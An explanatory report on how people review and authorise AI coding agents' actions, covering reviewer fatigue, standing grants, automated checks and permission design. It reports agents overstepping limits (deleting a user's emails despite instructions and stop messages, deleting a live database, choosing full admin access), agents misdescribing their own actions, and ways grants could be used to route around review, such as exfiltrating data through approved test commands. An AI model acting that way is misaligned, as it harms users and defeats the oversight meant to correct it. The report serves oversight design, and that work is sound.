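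Deference limits how much sending fewer requests can help. Suppose the developer, however rested, accepts the agent's account of 65% of bad requests, the rate at which Skitka's students followed wrong instructions. She would catch at most 35% of bad requests, even if she examined the rest perfectly. The true rate for approval requests is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Deference could help explain why Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands before they had time to tire.

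Judging first is harder for approvals than for diagnoses, because the developer can't evaluate a command without seeing what the agent has chosen. The screen could still hide the agent's explanation until she says what she thinks the command will do. If each prediction took ten seconds, she would spend 20 minutes a day on all 120 requests, but less than a minute on the three messages and two database changes. She could also decide before the task starts which files and recipients it should involve, which is much of the work of writing a standing grant.

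Making requests easier to check should also help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than working it out alone. A list of the files a command will delete is easier to check than a paragraph on why deleting them is safe.

### Does using agents erode the skill to review them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that deference gets worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in. A developer who lets an agent write her database code may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to spot a dangerous command.

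Developers often train AI systems on human approval, which can create a feedback loop. If tired or unskilled reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can reward agents for producing such requests, which are harder to review well.

The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its evidence for lost skill includes an observational study of endoscopists (doctors who examine the bowel with a camera) after exposure to AI, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and personal accounts from AI users. The endoscopy study is the closest to a test of professional skill, but an observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. Brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone would refuse a bad command. None of this evidence measures the catch rate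 of people who review agents over months, and the paper presents the feedback loop as a possibility.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail.

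Their proposed remedy is regular work without AI, which would take about 5% of the developer's working time if she did it for half a day every two weeks. If they are right, reducing the number of requests could also have a drawback, since a developer who answers 40 a day gets less practice than one who answers 120. But she would lose little practice if the 80 requests removed were for file edits that she was approving without reading.

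## Can asking less often make review safer?

The main argument for sending a reviewer fewer requests is that her attention is limited, and every needless request leaves less of it for the one she ought to refuse. But the agent then carries out some actions without asking, and a few of those may be bad. Whether asking less often makes review safer therefore depends on how much better she judges the remaining requests and how many bad actions no longer reach her.

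### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this argument into a formula. Let n be the number of requests the reviewer has answered and C her capacity, the number she can answer before her attention starts to slip. Her chance of catching a bad request is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

She catches every bad request up to request C, her capacity. After that, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, where it stays. If C is 25, she is certain to catch a bad request that comes tenth but has a 30% chance of catching one that comes sixtieth.

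Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Most were deliberately hard cases, and Turan judged that 83 of the 125 needed a person's approval or should never run. A program gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the others. Actions that scored below a threshold ran without review, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore run because it scored too low or because the reviewer was too tired to refuse it. Turan tried different thresholds to find the safest one.

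| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions that got through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, it was safer to hold back roughly a third of the actions than to send the reviewer everything.

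These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed, rather than measured, that reviewers get worse with every request, so the finding that extra requests eventually do harm is hardly surprising. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study that would fit the decline curve to real reviewers.

The test set also differs from ordinary work. Two-thirds of its actions were dangerous, compared with 1.7% of the developer's requests, so withholding any test action from the reviewer was risky. The safest threshold sent 80 actions to a reviewer who could handle 25. When nearly all requests are harmless, a company could let many more skip review, provided it could tell which ones were harmless.

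Other work suggests that reviewers improve before they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which Turan credits for the idea of a tiring reviewer, also simulates people, but their performance rises to a peak before it declines. If that is right, a reviewer who answers very few requests may never reach her peak. Airport screeners also seem to decline much more slowly than Turan's reviewer, who loses two percentage points with a single request past her capacity. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research center, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2% fewer prohibited items after ten minutes, and then got worse at an increasing rate.

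### The break-even point

Suppose the developer has a capacity of 25. By Turan's formula, she catches every bad request among her first 25, an average of 59% among the next 40, and 20% among the last 55. If bad requests are spread evenly over the day, she catches about 50% of them.

Now suppose she issues standing grants that leave her only 11 decisions. She never reaches her capacity, so she catches 100% of the bad requests she sees. But she never sees a bad action that falls inside a grant. If f is the share of bad actions that do, grants stop more bad actions than prompts when

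(1 − f) × catch rate with few requests > catch rate with many requests

which is the same as

f < 1 − (catch rate with many requests / catch rate with few requests)

With rates of 50% and 100%, grants win if fewer than half of the bad actions fall inside them.

Most of the gain comes from the first grant. Allowing file edits in the checkout folder leaves 40 requests, and the formula then gives an average catch rate of 94%. Removing another 29 requests adds only six percentage points, while each new grant creates another way for a bad action to go ahead unseen.

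The case for standing grants looks much weaker with measured figures. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 13.6% on average. If a reviewer with few requests catches 17% of the bad actions they see and one with many catches 13.6%, grants increase the total caught only if fewer than 20% of bad actions fall inside them. The table shows how many of 100 bad actions the reviewer would catch.

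| | Turan's formula, C = 25 | Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| No grants | 50 | 13.6 |
| Grants, with no bad actions inside them | 100 | 17 |
| Grants, with 10 bad actions inside them | 90 | 15.3 |
| Grants, with 20 bad actions inside them | 80 | 13.6 |
| Grants, with 50 bad actions inside them | 50 | 8.5 |

The two answers differ because Turan's reviewer catches every bad action when fresh. Asking her less often can catch up to 50 more per 100 bad actions, which can make up for many that go through inside a grant. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when fresh. Keeping them fresh would catch at most 3.4 more per 100, and a grant written slightly carelessly would cancel that gain. If they had caught 50% when fresh and still averaged 13.6%, using grants would catch more overall with up to 73% of bad actions inside them.

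The 20% break-even point may be too strict. Most of Anthropic's testers probably saw fewer than 120 prompts, and their early and late catch rates average about 10% over a full day, which raises the break-even point to 41%. Removing harmless requests also makes bad ones a larger share of those that remain. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the best catch rate rises from 15% with two bad requests in 120 to about 60% with two in 11, which puts the break-even point at about 75%. But a shorter list would help very little if testers missed commands because they trusted the agent or couldn't tell what the commands did.

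Fewer requests would also give the developer more time for each one. She could take three minutes over each of 11 decisions and finish in 33 minutes, less than the 40 minutes needed for 120 requests at 20 seconds each. She could use the extra time on each decision to look at the agent's earlier steps, which helped volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study catch more bad requests. Turan's formula omits this benefit, which may matter more than avoiding fatigue for a reviewer who misses most bad requests even when fresh.

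### Which decisions deserve a person

The break-even calculation treats all bad actions as equally harmful, although a leaked customer list does far more damage than a botched file edit.

Suppose an agent attempts ten bad actions over several months. Eight are botched file edits that take ten minutes each to fix, and the other two would each take a 40-hour week. A grant for file edits covers 80% of the bad actions but less than 2% of the harm. If f stands for the share of harm instead of the share of actions, the grant passes even the strict 20% test.

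This suggests reserving a person's attention for actions that are irreversible, costly or likely to affect other people. Anthropic uses similar categories in its automated check, whose more than twenty default blocking rules cover permanent deletion, sending internal data outside, weakening security, and interfering with shared systems or other people's work. In one incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In another, Anthropic reports, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only billing access chose a role with full administrative control.

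The case for asking less often depends on the reviewer's limits, so a company can't decide how often to ask from the stakes alone. Turan counted letting through an action that should never run as 50 times as bad as a needless request. With those weights and a reviewer who never tired, asking about almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

People may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It labeled 45 safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's role-play is weak evidence of how people would judge, and these were hard cases. Still, an employer probably can't leave "ask me about anything risky" to each developer's interpretation.

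### Plans and checkpoints

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. The number of steps in a plan could by itself explain this difference.

Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step of a plan, the same as for a single request, and the objections are independent. The chance of at least one objection to a 16-step plan is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. Users could therefore reject 39% of these plans without judging any step more critically than a single request. To compare people's judgment, Anthropic would have to report how many of the rejected plans were bad and how many bad plans users approved.

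Approving a plan doesn't guarantee a good result, either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study in which users could add, rewrite and split the steps of an agent's plan, cautions that even high-quality plans may be incorrect. The agent may also do something other than what it describes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people supervise commercial agents and found this to be the most common error. In one case, the log gave July 4 as the start of a hotel stay, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected July 9.

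Zhou and colleagues then tested confirmation points within a task. If an agent gets each step right 91% of the time, it has a 69% chance of completing four steps without a mistake but only a 32% chance of completing twelve. Frequent checks catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, but they take up the user's time. The researchers' method works backward from the end of a task to choose the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time, including the time to find and redo faulty steps.

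In the experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated checkpoints and a single check at the end. Checkpoints reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They cut task time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to review.

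The experiment supports asking at well-chosen moments, but it measured time rather than the catch rate. Six of every seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to look closely. In simulations, the time needed was high with very few or very many checks and lowest in between. This resembles Turan's result, though Zhou and colleagues did not assume that people tire.

Their method also assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. For a 16-step task with 99% accuracy per step, it places a single check at the end, which would be too late to stop the message with the customer list. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest that future systems could require confirmation of high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. They also found that users wanted few checks on tasks that seemed easy to them, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at those tasks.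 Users' sense of difficulty may be a poor guide to where checks belong.

### Planted tests

To use the break-even formula, an employer needs to know its reviewers' catch rates. Airports have long measured something similar with threat image projection, a system that adds fake weapons to X-ray images. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, screeners who score too low must take extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

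The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who scored higher on the planted images also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in score.

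The scores also made screeners look better than they were. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, but a higher share of the planted images. Some planted images may be too easy to recognize. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images and found that 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on top of a purse. A planted command that had nothing to do with the developer's online shop would stand out in the same way.

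Measuring one person's performance takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a rough ranking, and that decisions with consequences for the individual would require several hundred. At their airport, 2.9% of images contained a planted threat. At that rate, the developer would complete 100 tests in about 29 working days if she answered 120 requests a day, but would need more than 300 working days if she answered 11. So the grants that protect her attention also make it harder to check whether she is attentive. Her employer could plant one test a day, which would take 100 working days and make about one in twelve of her requests fake. Alternatively, it could combine the results of a whole team.

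Planted tests can also improve detection, at least for threats that resemble them. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted tests raised the share of rare targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In the laboratory experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases increased both correct detections and false alarms. If the developer responded the same way, she would stop more bad actions but also refuse more harmless ones.

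Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it planted nothing. They therefore recommend continuing covert tests with real objects.

### Automated review

A company can also reduce requests by having a second model review the agent's actions. By 12 November 2026, this was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's check has two stages. In the March evaluation described earlier, the fast first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. A slower second stage, which rechecked the blocked actions, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as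 something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the developer would still decide on the change to the live database.

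## How does a standing grant work?

A standing grant is a record that a program consults before each action an agent takes. The agent's language model proposes the action, and the program, which is ordinary software, compares it with the record. The developer who let her agent edit the shop's checkout folder until six o'clock could write that permission down like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
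| Given by | The developer |
| Held by | The coding agent working on the checkout |
| Permitted action | Create or change a file |
| Resources | Files in the checkout folder |
| Argument limits | The file's real location must be inside the folder |
| Budget | 150 edits |
| Start | 9 a.m. today |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today |
| Passing on | Not allowed |
| Revocation | The developer can cancel it in her settings at any time |

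A grant can't exceed the giver's authority or company policy, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. If the developer isn't allowed to change the live database, she can't authorize her agent to do it. Naming the agent that holds the grant stops other agents on her computer from using it.

The argument limit is needed in addition to the resource field because a link inside the checkout folder can point to a file somewhere else. The program therefore has to check where the file really is. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes the same safeguard. A rule that allows access to a folder covers a linked file only if both the link and its target match the rule.

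The developer expects about 80 edits. A budget of 150 leaves room for a busy day but stops an agent stuck in a loop from rewriting thousands of files. The entry on whether the agent can pass on its permission matters because agents often give parts of a task to other agents, and the developer may not want those agents to inherit it.

### How the program decides

For each action, the program could follow these steps:

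1. **Describe the action.** Work out the tool, the files or recipients, the other arguments and the likely effects. If any of this is unclear, go to step 4.
2. **Check the prohibitions.** If one matches, refuse the action, even if a grant also covers it.
3. **Look for a live grant.** It must belong to this agent, have started, not have expired, not have been revoked and have some budget left. It must also cover the action, the resources and the arguments. If such a grant exists, subtract one from its budget and run the action.
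4. **Ask the reviewer.** A "yes" covers this action only, unless she decides to write a new grant. If nobody answers, the action doesn't run.
5. **Log the result**, along with the grant or the person that allowed it.

In step 3, one grant has to cover the whole action. Otherwise a program might combine permission to edit the checkout folder with permission to read the payroll folder and let the agent edit the payroll folder.

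Claude Code follows a similar order. It checks rules that deny an action, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow the action, and applies the first one that matches. Companies can add their own checks that run earlier, but Anthropic notes that approval from such a check doesn't skip the deny rules or the rules that require a prompt. The developer could therefore require a prompt for every database change, and no broader permission would override it.

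This order is predictable, but it doesn't allow exceptions to a ban. Anthropic explains that a ban on all commands for a cloud provider also blocks a harmless command for listing files, even if another rule specifically allows that command.

Claude Code also asks for permission to run any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. If a command joins several others, each one needs permission, so permission for a test run doesn't cover a deletion added to the end of it.

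The program has to check an action when it happens, not when the agent plans it. If the agent prepares an edit at 5:50 but carries it out at 6:10, after the grant has expired, the program should request approval. When several agents share a budget with one edit left, two of them could check it at the same moment and both go ahead. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system with budgets, and the system's guarantee holds only if the program decides on one action at a time.

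The log lets the developer review a sample of the actions she never saw. If one turns out to be harmful, she can find the grant that allowed it and cancel or narrow that grant.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists worked out most of these ideas long before AI agents existed. The standard early account is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, from 1975. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a university course page, quotes two of its design principles. Least privilege means every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means the system must check every access to every object.

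A "don't ask again" click on a broad command violates least privilege. A standing grant reduces the number of prompts but is compatible with complete mediation, because the program still checks all 120 of the agent's actions. The developer sees only the ones that no grant covers.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish two ways to store permissions. A system can keep a list of the people who may use each object, or it can give each user a capability, an "unforgeable ticket" that proves the right to use a particular object. A ticket is easier to pass on than a place on a list, but harder to revoke, because someone has to find every copy or make the system reject it.

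Time limits came into everyday use with systems for logging in. Kerberos, which MIT developed in the 1980s, gives a user a ticket that proves her identity to other computers on a network and typically expires within a day. On Unix-like systems, `sudo` requires a password to run a command with an administrator's powers, then typically doesn't require it again for the next few minutes. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* connects such temporary rights to least privilege, since the user doesn't have to work as an administrator all day.

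Neither a Kerberos ticket nor the `sudo` timer is quite a standing grant. The ticket establishes who someone is, but each service still decides what that person may do. The timer records that the user recently typed a password, but not which command she typed it for. Until the timer expires, she can run any administrator command that her account permits, and an agent that shares her terminal might be able to do the same.

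OAuth, the standard behind screens on which an app requests access to someone's calendar, adds a scope, a fixed set of permissions that the user approves in advance. The app then receives a token to present with each request. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working document submitted to the internet's main standards body, argues that scopes are too crude for agents. In one example, a research agent downloads hundreds of papers through its user's subscription, and the database locks his account because the traffic looks like an attack. He would have liked to allow 100 papers an hour, but a standard OAuth scope can't express a limit on rate, volume or time of day.

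Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced macaroons, which are tokens that can carry such limits. Each macaroon has a list of restrictions, and anyone who holds it can add a restriction but not remove one. This works because of HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code from which it is practically impossible to recover the key.

Suppose the file server has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for the checkout folder until six o'clock. It computes three codes, using each one as the key for the next:

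s₀ = HMAC(K, "grant 1")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder is checkout")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time is before 18:00")

The agent receives the three messages and only the last code, s₂. If it wants a helper agent to edit a single file, it can add a restriction without contacting the server:

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "file is payment.js")

The helper receives the four messages and s₃. When it asks to edit a file, the server recomputes the chain from K and checks that the result is s₃ and that every restriction holds. To remove the restriction to one file, the helper would need s₂, which it can't work out from s₃. Adding "time is before 20:00" wouldn't give it two more hours, because the earlier limit would still apply.

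The agent keeps its own broader macaroon, so the added restriction binds only the helper. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it, unless one of its restrictions ties it to a particular device or user. The cryptography protects only the restrictions that somebody wrote. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system that combines macaroons with a language model that chooses the scope. The macaroon enforces that scope even if the model chose it badly.

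### Why the name of a tool is too coarse

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to services such as email or file storage. Users can often click "always allow" for one of these tools, which grants permission by tool name. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong.

In one example, a user asks an agent to answer a question about a product. The agent searches the sales folder for prices and emails a brochure, and the user permanently approves both the search and email tools. Later, the agent searches the user's whole home directory, finds a sensitive file and emails it. The program that checks permissions doesn't stop this because it checks only whether the user has approved each tool.

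The developer would run the same risk if she allowed her agent's email tool by name. The permission would cover her two harmless messages, but also the one with the customer list.

Li and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that sits between the agent and its tools and describes each call in four ways:

- **Input:** where the data comes from, such as one file, a folder or anywhere on the computer.
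- **Destination:** where the data goes, such as the agent's own working memory, the local network or the internet.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the data is private, or derives from something private.
- **Effects:** whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs something.

An approval sets a boundary in the same four terms. If a call has input i, destination d, sensitivity s and effects e, and the boundary has I, D, S and E, the call may run without a prompt when

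i ⊑ I and d ⊑ D and s ⊑ S and e ⊑ E

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". One file is no broader than its folder, and a folder is no broader than the whole computer. Reading is no broader than reading and writing.

Suppose the user lets the agent search the sales folder, and neither of its next two searches involves data marked as private.

| | Approved boundary | Search of the sales folder | Search of the home directory |
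|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The sales folder | Inside | Outside |
| Destination | The agent's memory | Inside | Inside |
| Sensitivity | Not private | Inside | Inside |
| Effects | Read | Inside | Inside |
| Result | | Runs | ConLeash asks |

The grant covers a call only if all four parts match, so it excludes the search of the home directory because of its input alone. It would also exclude a call to delete a file in the sales folder, because the folder matches but the effects don't.

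When ConLeash asks for approval, it offers the user several scopes, such as this file, this folder or the folder above it. The user's choice becomes a new boundary, so ConLeash builds up grants from questions it has to ask anyway. If two rules cover the same call, the narrower one normally applies. If equally narrow rules conflict, ConLeash asks the user. Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, which no approval can override.

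ConLeash also tracks private data from one step to the next. If the agent compresses a private file and tries to email the archive, the archive still counts as private, so a ban on sending private files outside the company applies to it. This could help with the kind of request that Hossain and colleagues tested, in which a file with a harmless name contained raw invoices.

The researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, which contained 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. Permissions based on tool names flagged none of these calls, and ConLeash flagged 278. In one session, an agent working on one project later deleted a folder in another. Claude Code's automated check flagged six of the calls, but it judges whether an action is dangerous, not whether it stays within an earlier approval.

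The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary to decide which calls went too far. The result shows that the program applies this definition reliably and that tool names aren't enough to apply it, but not how many of the 291 calls would have caused harm.

ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each call, which takes nearly five seconds. A wrong description can lead to a needless prompt or a missed one. The system then compares the description with its rules, which takes about eight milliseconds and always gives the same answer for the same description. It also cannot express "allow for today", so its approvals lack the expiry that a standing grant needs.

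### The developer's three grants

The developer could cover most of her agent's work for the day with three grants. Each expires at six o'clock, and the agent may not pass any of them on.

| Grant | Scope | Budget | Actions inside | Actions outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | Files in the checkout folder | 150 | 78 | 2 |
| Tests | The project's test command, exactly as written | 40 | 25 | 0 |
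| Packages | Names and versions on the project's package list at 9 a.m. | 15 | 9 | 1 |

During the afternoon, the agent decides it needs a package that isn't on the list. The list is in the main project folder, outside the checkout folder, so the agent has to ask before adding the package. It asks again before installing it, because the grant covers only the packages that were on the list at nine. The other edit outside the folder changes a settings file that the whole shop uses.

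The three grants cover 112 of the 120 actions. The developer still answers eight requests: two edits, one installation, three messages and two database changes. Both bad requests are among these eight. Including the three decisions about the grants, she makes 11 decisions instead of 120. She can also wait to write each grant until the first request of its kind arrives. The decision about the grant then replaces the decision about that request, so the total is still 11.

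The exact scope of the package grant matters. If it covered whatever was on the list at the time, and the edit grant covered the whole project, the agent could add any package to the list and then install it without asking, even though each grant would look reasonable on its own.

The grants for edits and tests have a similar problem, and narrower wording doesn't solve it. Tests are programs, so if they are in the checkout folder, or run code from it, the agent can write code that sends the customer list to an outside address and then run it with the approved test command. Neither the edit nor the test run would produce an approval request. The grant limits only which commands the agent can start, so the developer also needs to limit what the tests can reach, for example by running them in a sandbox with no internet access and no connection to the live database.

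### What current products store

Claude Code offers approvals of three lengths, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| Approval | What it covers | What Claude Code saves | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | The action on the screen | No rule | After that action |
| Session | File edits | No rule in the settings file | When the session ends |
| Lasting | A shell command or pattern, within one project | A rule in the project's settings file | When someone removes the rule |

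A saved rule consists of a tool name and usually a pattern, such as the test command followed by any options. It has no field for an end date, a budget or a reason. The developer could match the scope of her three grants fairly closely in this format, but she would have to remember to delete the rules at six o'clock.

How long a permission lasts doesn't match its risk very well. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, even though version control can usually undo the edits, while permission to run a command lasts indefinitely. But a saved command rule is often narrower than permission to edit files, and Claude Code offers to save one only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

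Patterns can still allow more than they appear to. A rule that allows anything after `devbox run`, which starts a command inside a prepared environment, also allows a command that deletes the whole folder. Prohibitions can also miss commands they are meant to block. A rule against `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't stop an agent that writes the same command as `git -C . push`. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule about a command's text isn't a security boundary, and recommends a sandbox where the limit has to hold.

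Rules for MCP tools are coarser. In a settings file, a user can allow such a tool by name but can't restrict its arguments, which is the problem Li and colleagues describe. A company that wants to limit an email tool to certain recipients has to write its own check or use other software.

In other products, the settings don't always match what the agent does. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but it created a draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the system had marked the action as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt every time.

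Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw folder access from within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's computer. A new session started without the permission, but an old one still had it when they reopened it. OpenAI's Codex has a clearly labeled setting that lets a second model review actions. Users can turn it off, but it applies to every tool in the session, so they can't keep manual approval for email alone. Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from the outside, and the vendors may have changed them since.

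They also surveyed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Twelve reduce the work of writing rules, for example by accepting plain language or by predicting what the user would want. Eleven express the rules in a formal language, and twelve enforce them so that the same request always gets the same answer. None fully achieves all three.

Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow changes only between sessions. Another two update their rules from the user's answers but offer no way to prevent or undo the update. A reviewer who clicked "allow" without reading could therefore create a permanent permission by accident. Most commercial agents, by contrast, let users change their settings over time.

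### Enforced grants and written instructions

Users often try to limit an agent by telling it what not to do. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. It began deleting her emails anyway, hundreds of them according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

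The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Her instruction disappeared in the process. She sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that when she confronted the agent afterwards, it admitted breaking the instruction and promised not to do it again. Compaction could remove that promise too, because it was also only text in a conversation.

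The weakness doesn't depend on the user's experience, although Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. An instruction is one of many pieces of text that influence what a model does next, and the model may lose it, misread it or give more weight to something else. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and all its backups in one step, although the agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive actions.

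Moving the instruction to a permanent file solves only part of the problem. Agents like OpenClaw read files that describe their role and rules. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that these files guide the model but don't enforce anything, so text the agent reads later can override them. Anthropic likewise says that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt or project file affect what the model tries to do, while the program enforces the permission rules regardless.

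If a program had required approval for every deletion, compaction couldn't have removed that requirement. The program would still have had to detect each deletion, which wasn't trivial here. Yue's screenshots show the agent running shell commands, some of which searched for old emails and deleted them in a loop. A grant that allowed all shell commands would have allowed those too.

The rules also have to be stored where the agent can't change them. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of this type and found that all four controlled file access at the same privilege level as the part that reads incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that part may be able to get around the control. Claude Code normally prompts the user before the agent changes the settings folder, but not in the mode that turns prompts off.

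Yue's messages telling the agent to stop, like her original instruction, relied on the model to obey. She had to shut down its processes on the computer to stop it. If a separate program had checked each command against an active grant, she could have revoked the grant from her phone, and the next deletion would have failed whether or not the model obeyed.

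## How long should a grant last, and how does it end?

The developer's three grants lapse at six o'clock, so she has to decide every morning whether to renew them. Longer grants would save her that work, but a permission that was sensible on Monday may no longer be sensible by Thursday. She might move to another project, or a colleague might put a file of payment keys in the checkout folder, and the agent could still edit everything in that folder.

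### A simple model

The trade-off can be put into a formula. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose each renewal takes the developer c minutes and a grant lasts T days. Each day there is a chance k that a change in circumstances makes the grant unsuitable. From then on, she loses an average of h minutes a day to damage and repairs, until the grant lapses and she declines to renew it.

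Renewals cost c/T minutes a day. The chance of a change during one grant is about k·T. On average the change comes halfway through, so the outdated grant stays in force for another T/2 days and costs h·T/2 minutes. Multiplying the two and dividing by the T days gives the daily cost of outdated grants, so

cost per day = c/T + k·h·T/2

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

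T = √(2c / (k·h))

If a renewal takes one minute, circumstances change about once every 50 days (k = 0.02) and an outdated grant wastes four minutes a day, the best duration is five days.

| Duration of the grant | Renewals (minutes per day) | Outdated grants (minutes per day) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 days | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 5 days | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
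| 10 days | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 days | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The formula is an approximation that works when k·T is small. It overstates the harm from outdated grants by about 3% at five days and about 14% at 20 days.

The developer doesn't need to get the duration exactly right, since a grant twice or half as long as the best duration raises the total by only a quarter. The best duration also changes less than the stakes do. If an outdated grant did a hundred times as much damage per day, the best duration would fall to a tenth of its length, which is half a day.

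The model's biggest omission is rare catastrophe. An average loss of four minutes a day could mean losing a few minutes every day, or nothing for 999 days and then 4,000 minutes at once. Both count the same in the formula, but a small company might survive only the first. The developer shouldn't issue a standing grant at all where a single misuse could be ruinous, because the misuse could happen on the first day, before the grant expires.

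The model also leaves out the time lost when a grant lapses at a bad moment. If one lapse in ten stops an overnight job and wastes an hour, that adds an average of six minutes to each renewal. The best duration then rises from five days to 13.

### What can end a grant

A clock is the simplest way to end a grant, but there are others.

| What ends the grant | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
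| A set time | Six o'clock today | The time may have nothing to do with the work |
| The end of the task | The new checkout page is live | Someone has to decide when the task is over |
| A number of uses | 150 edits | A single use can do serious harm |
| A spending limit | $200 of rented computing | Much of the possible harm costs nothing at the time |
| Disuse | No edits for 30 days | A harmful grant in daily use never lapses |
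| A change of circumstances | The agent has read customer data | Software has to detect the change |

A grant can have several of these end conditions and expire when the first is met. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, ends an agent's access when its task ends, but also sets a maximum lifetime that no renewal can extend. Without that maximum, an agent that never finished its task would keep its access indefinitely.

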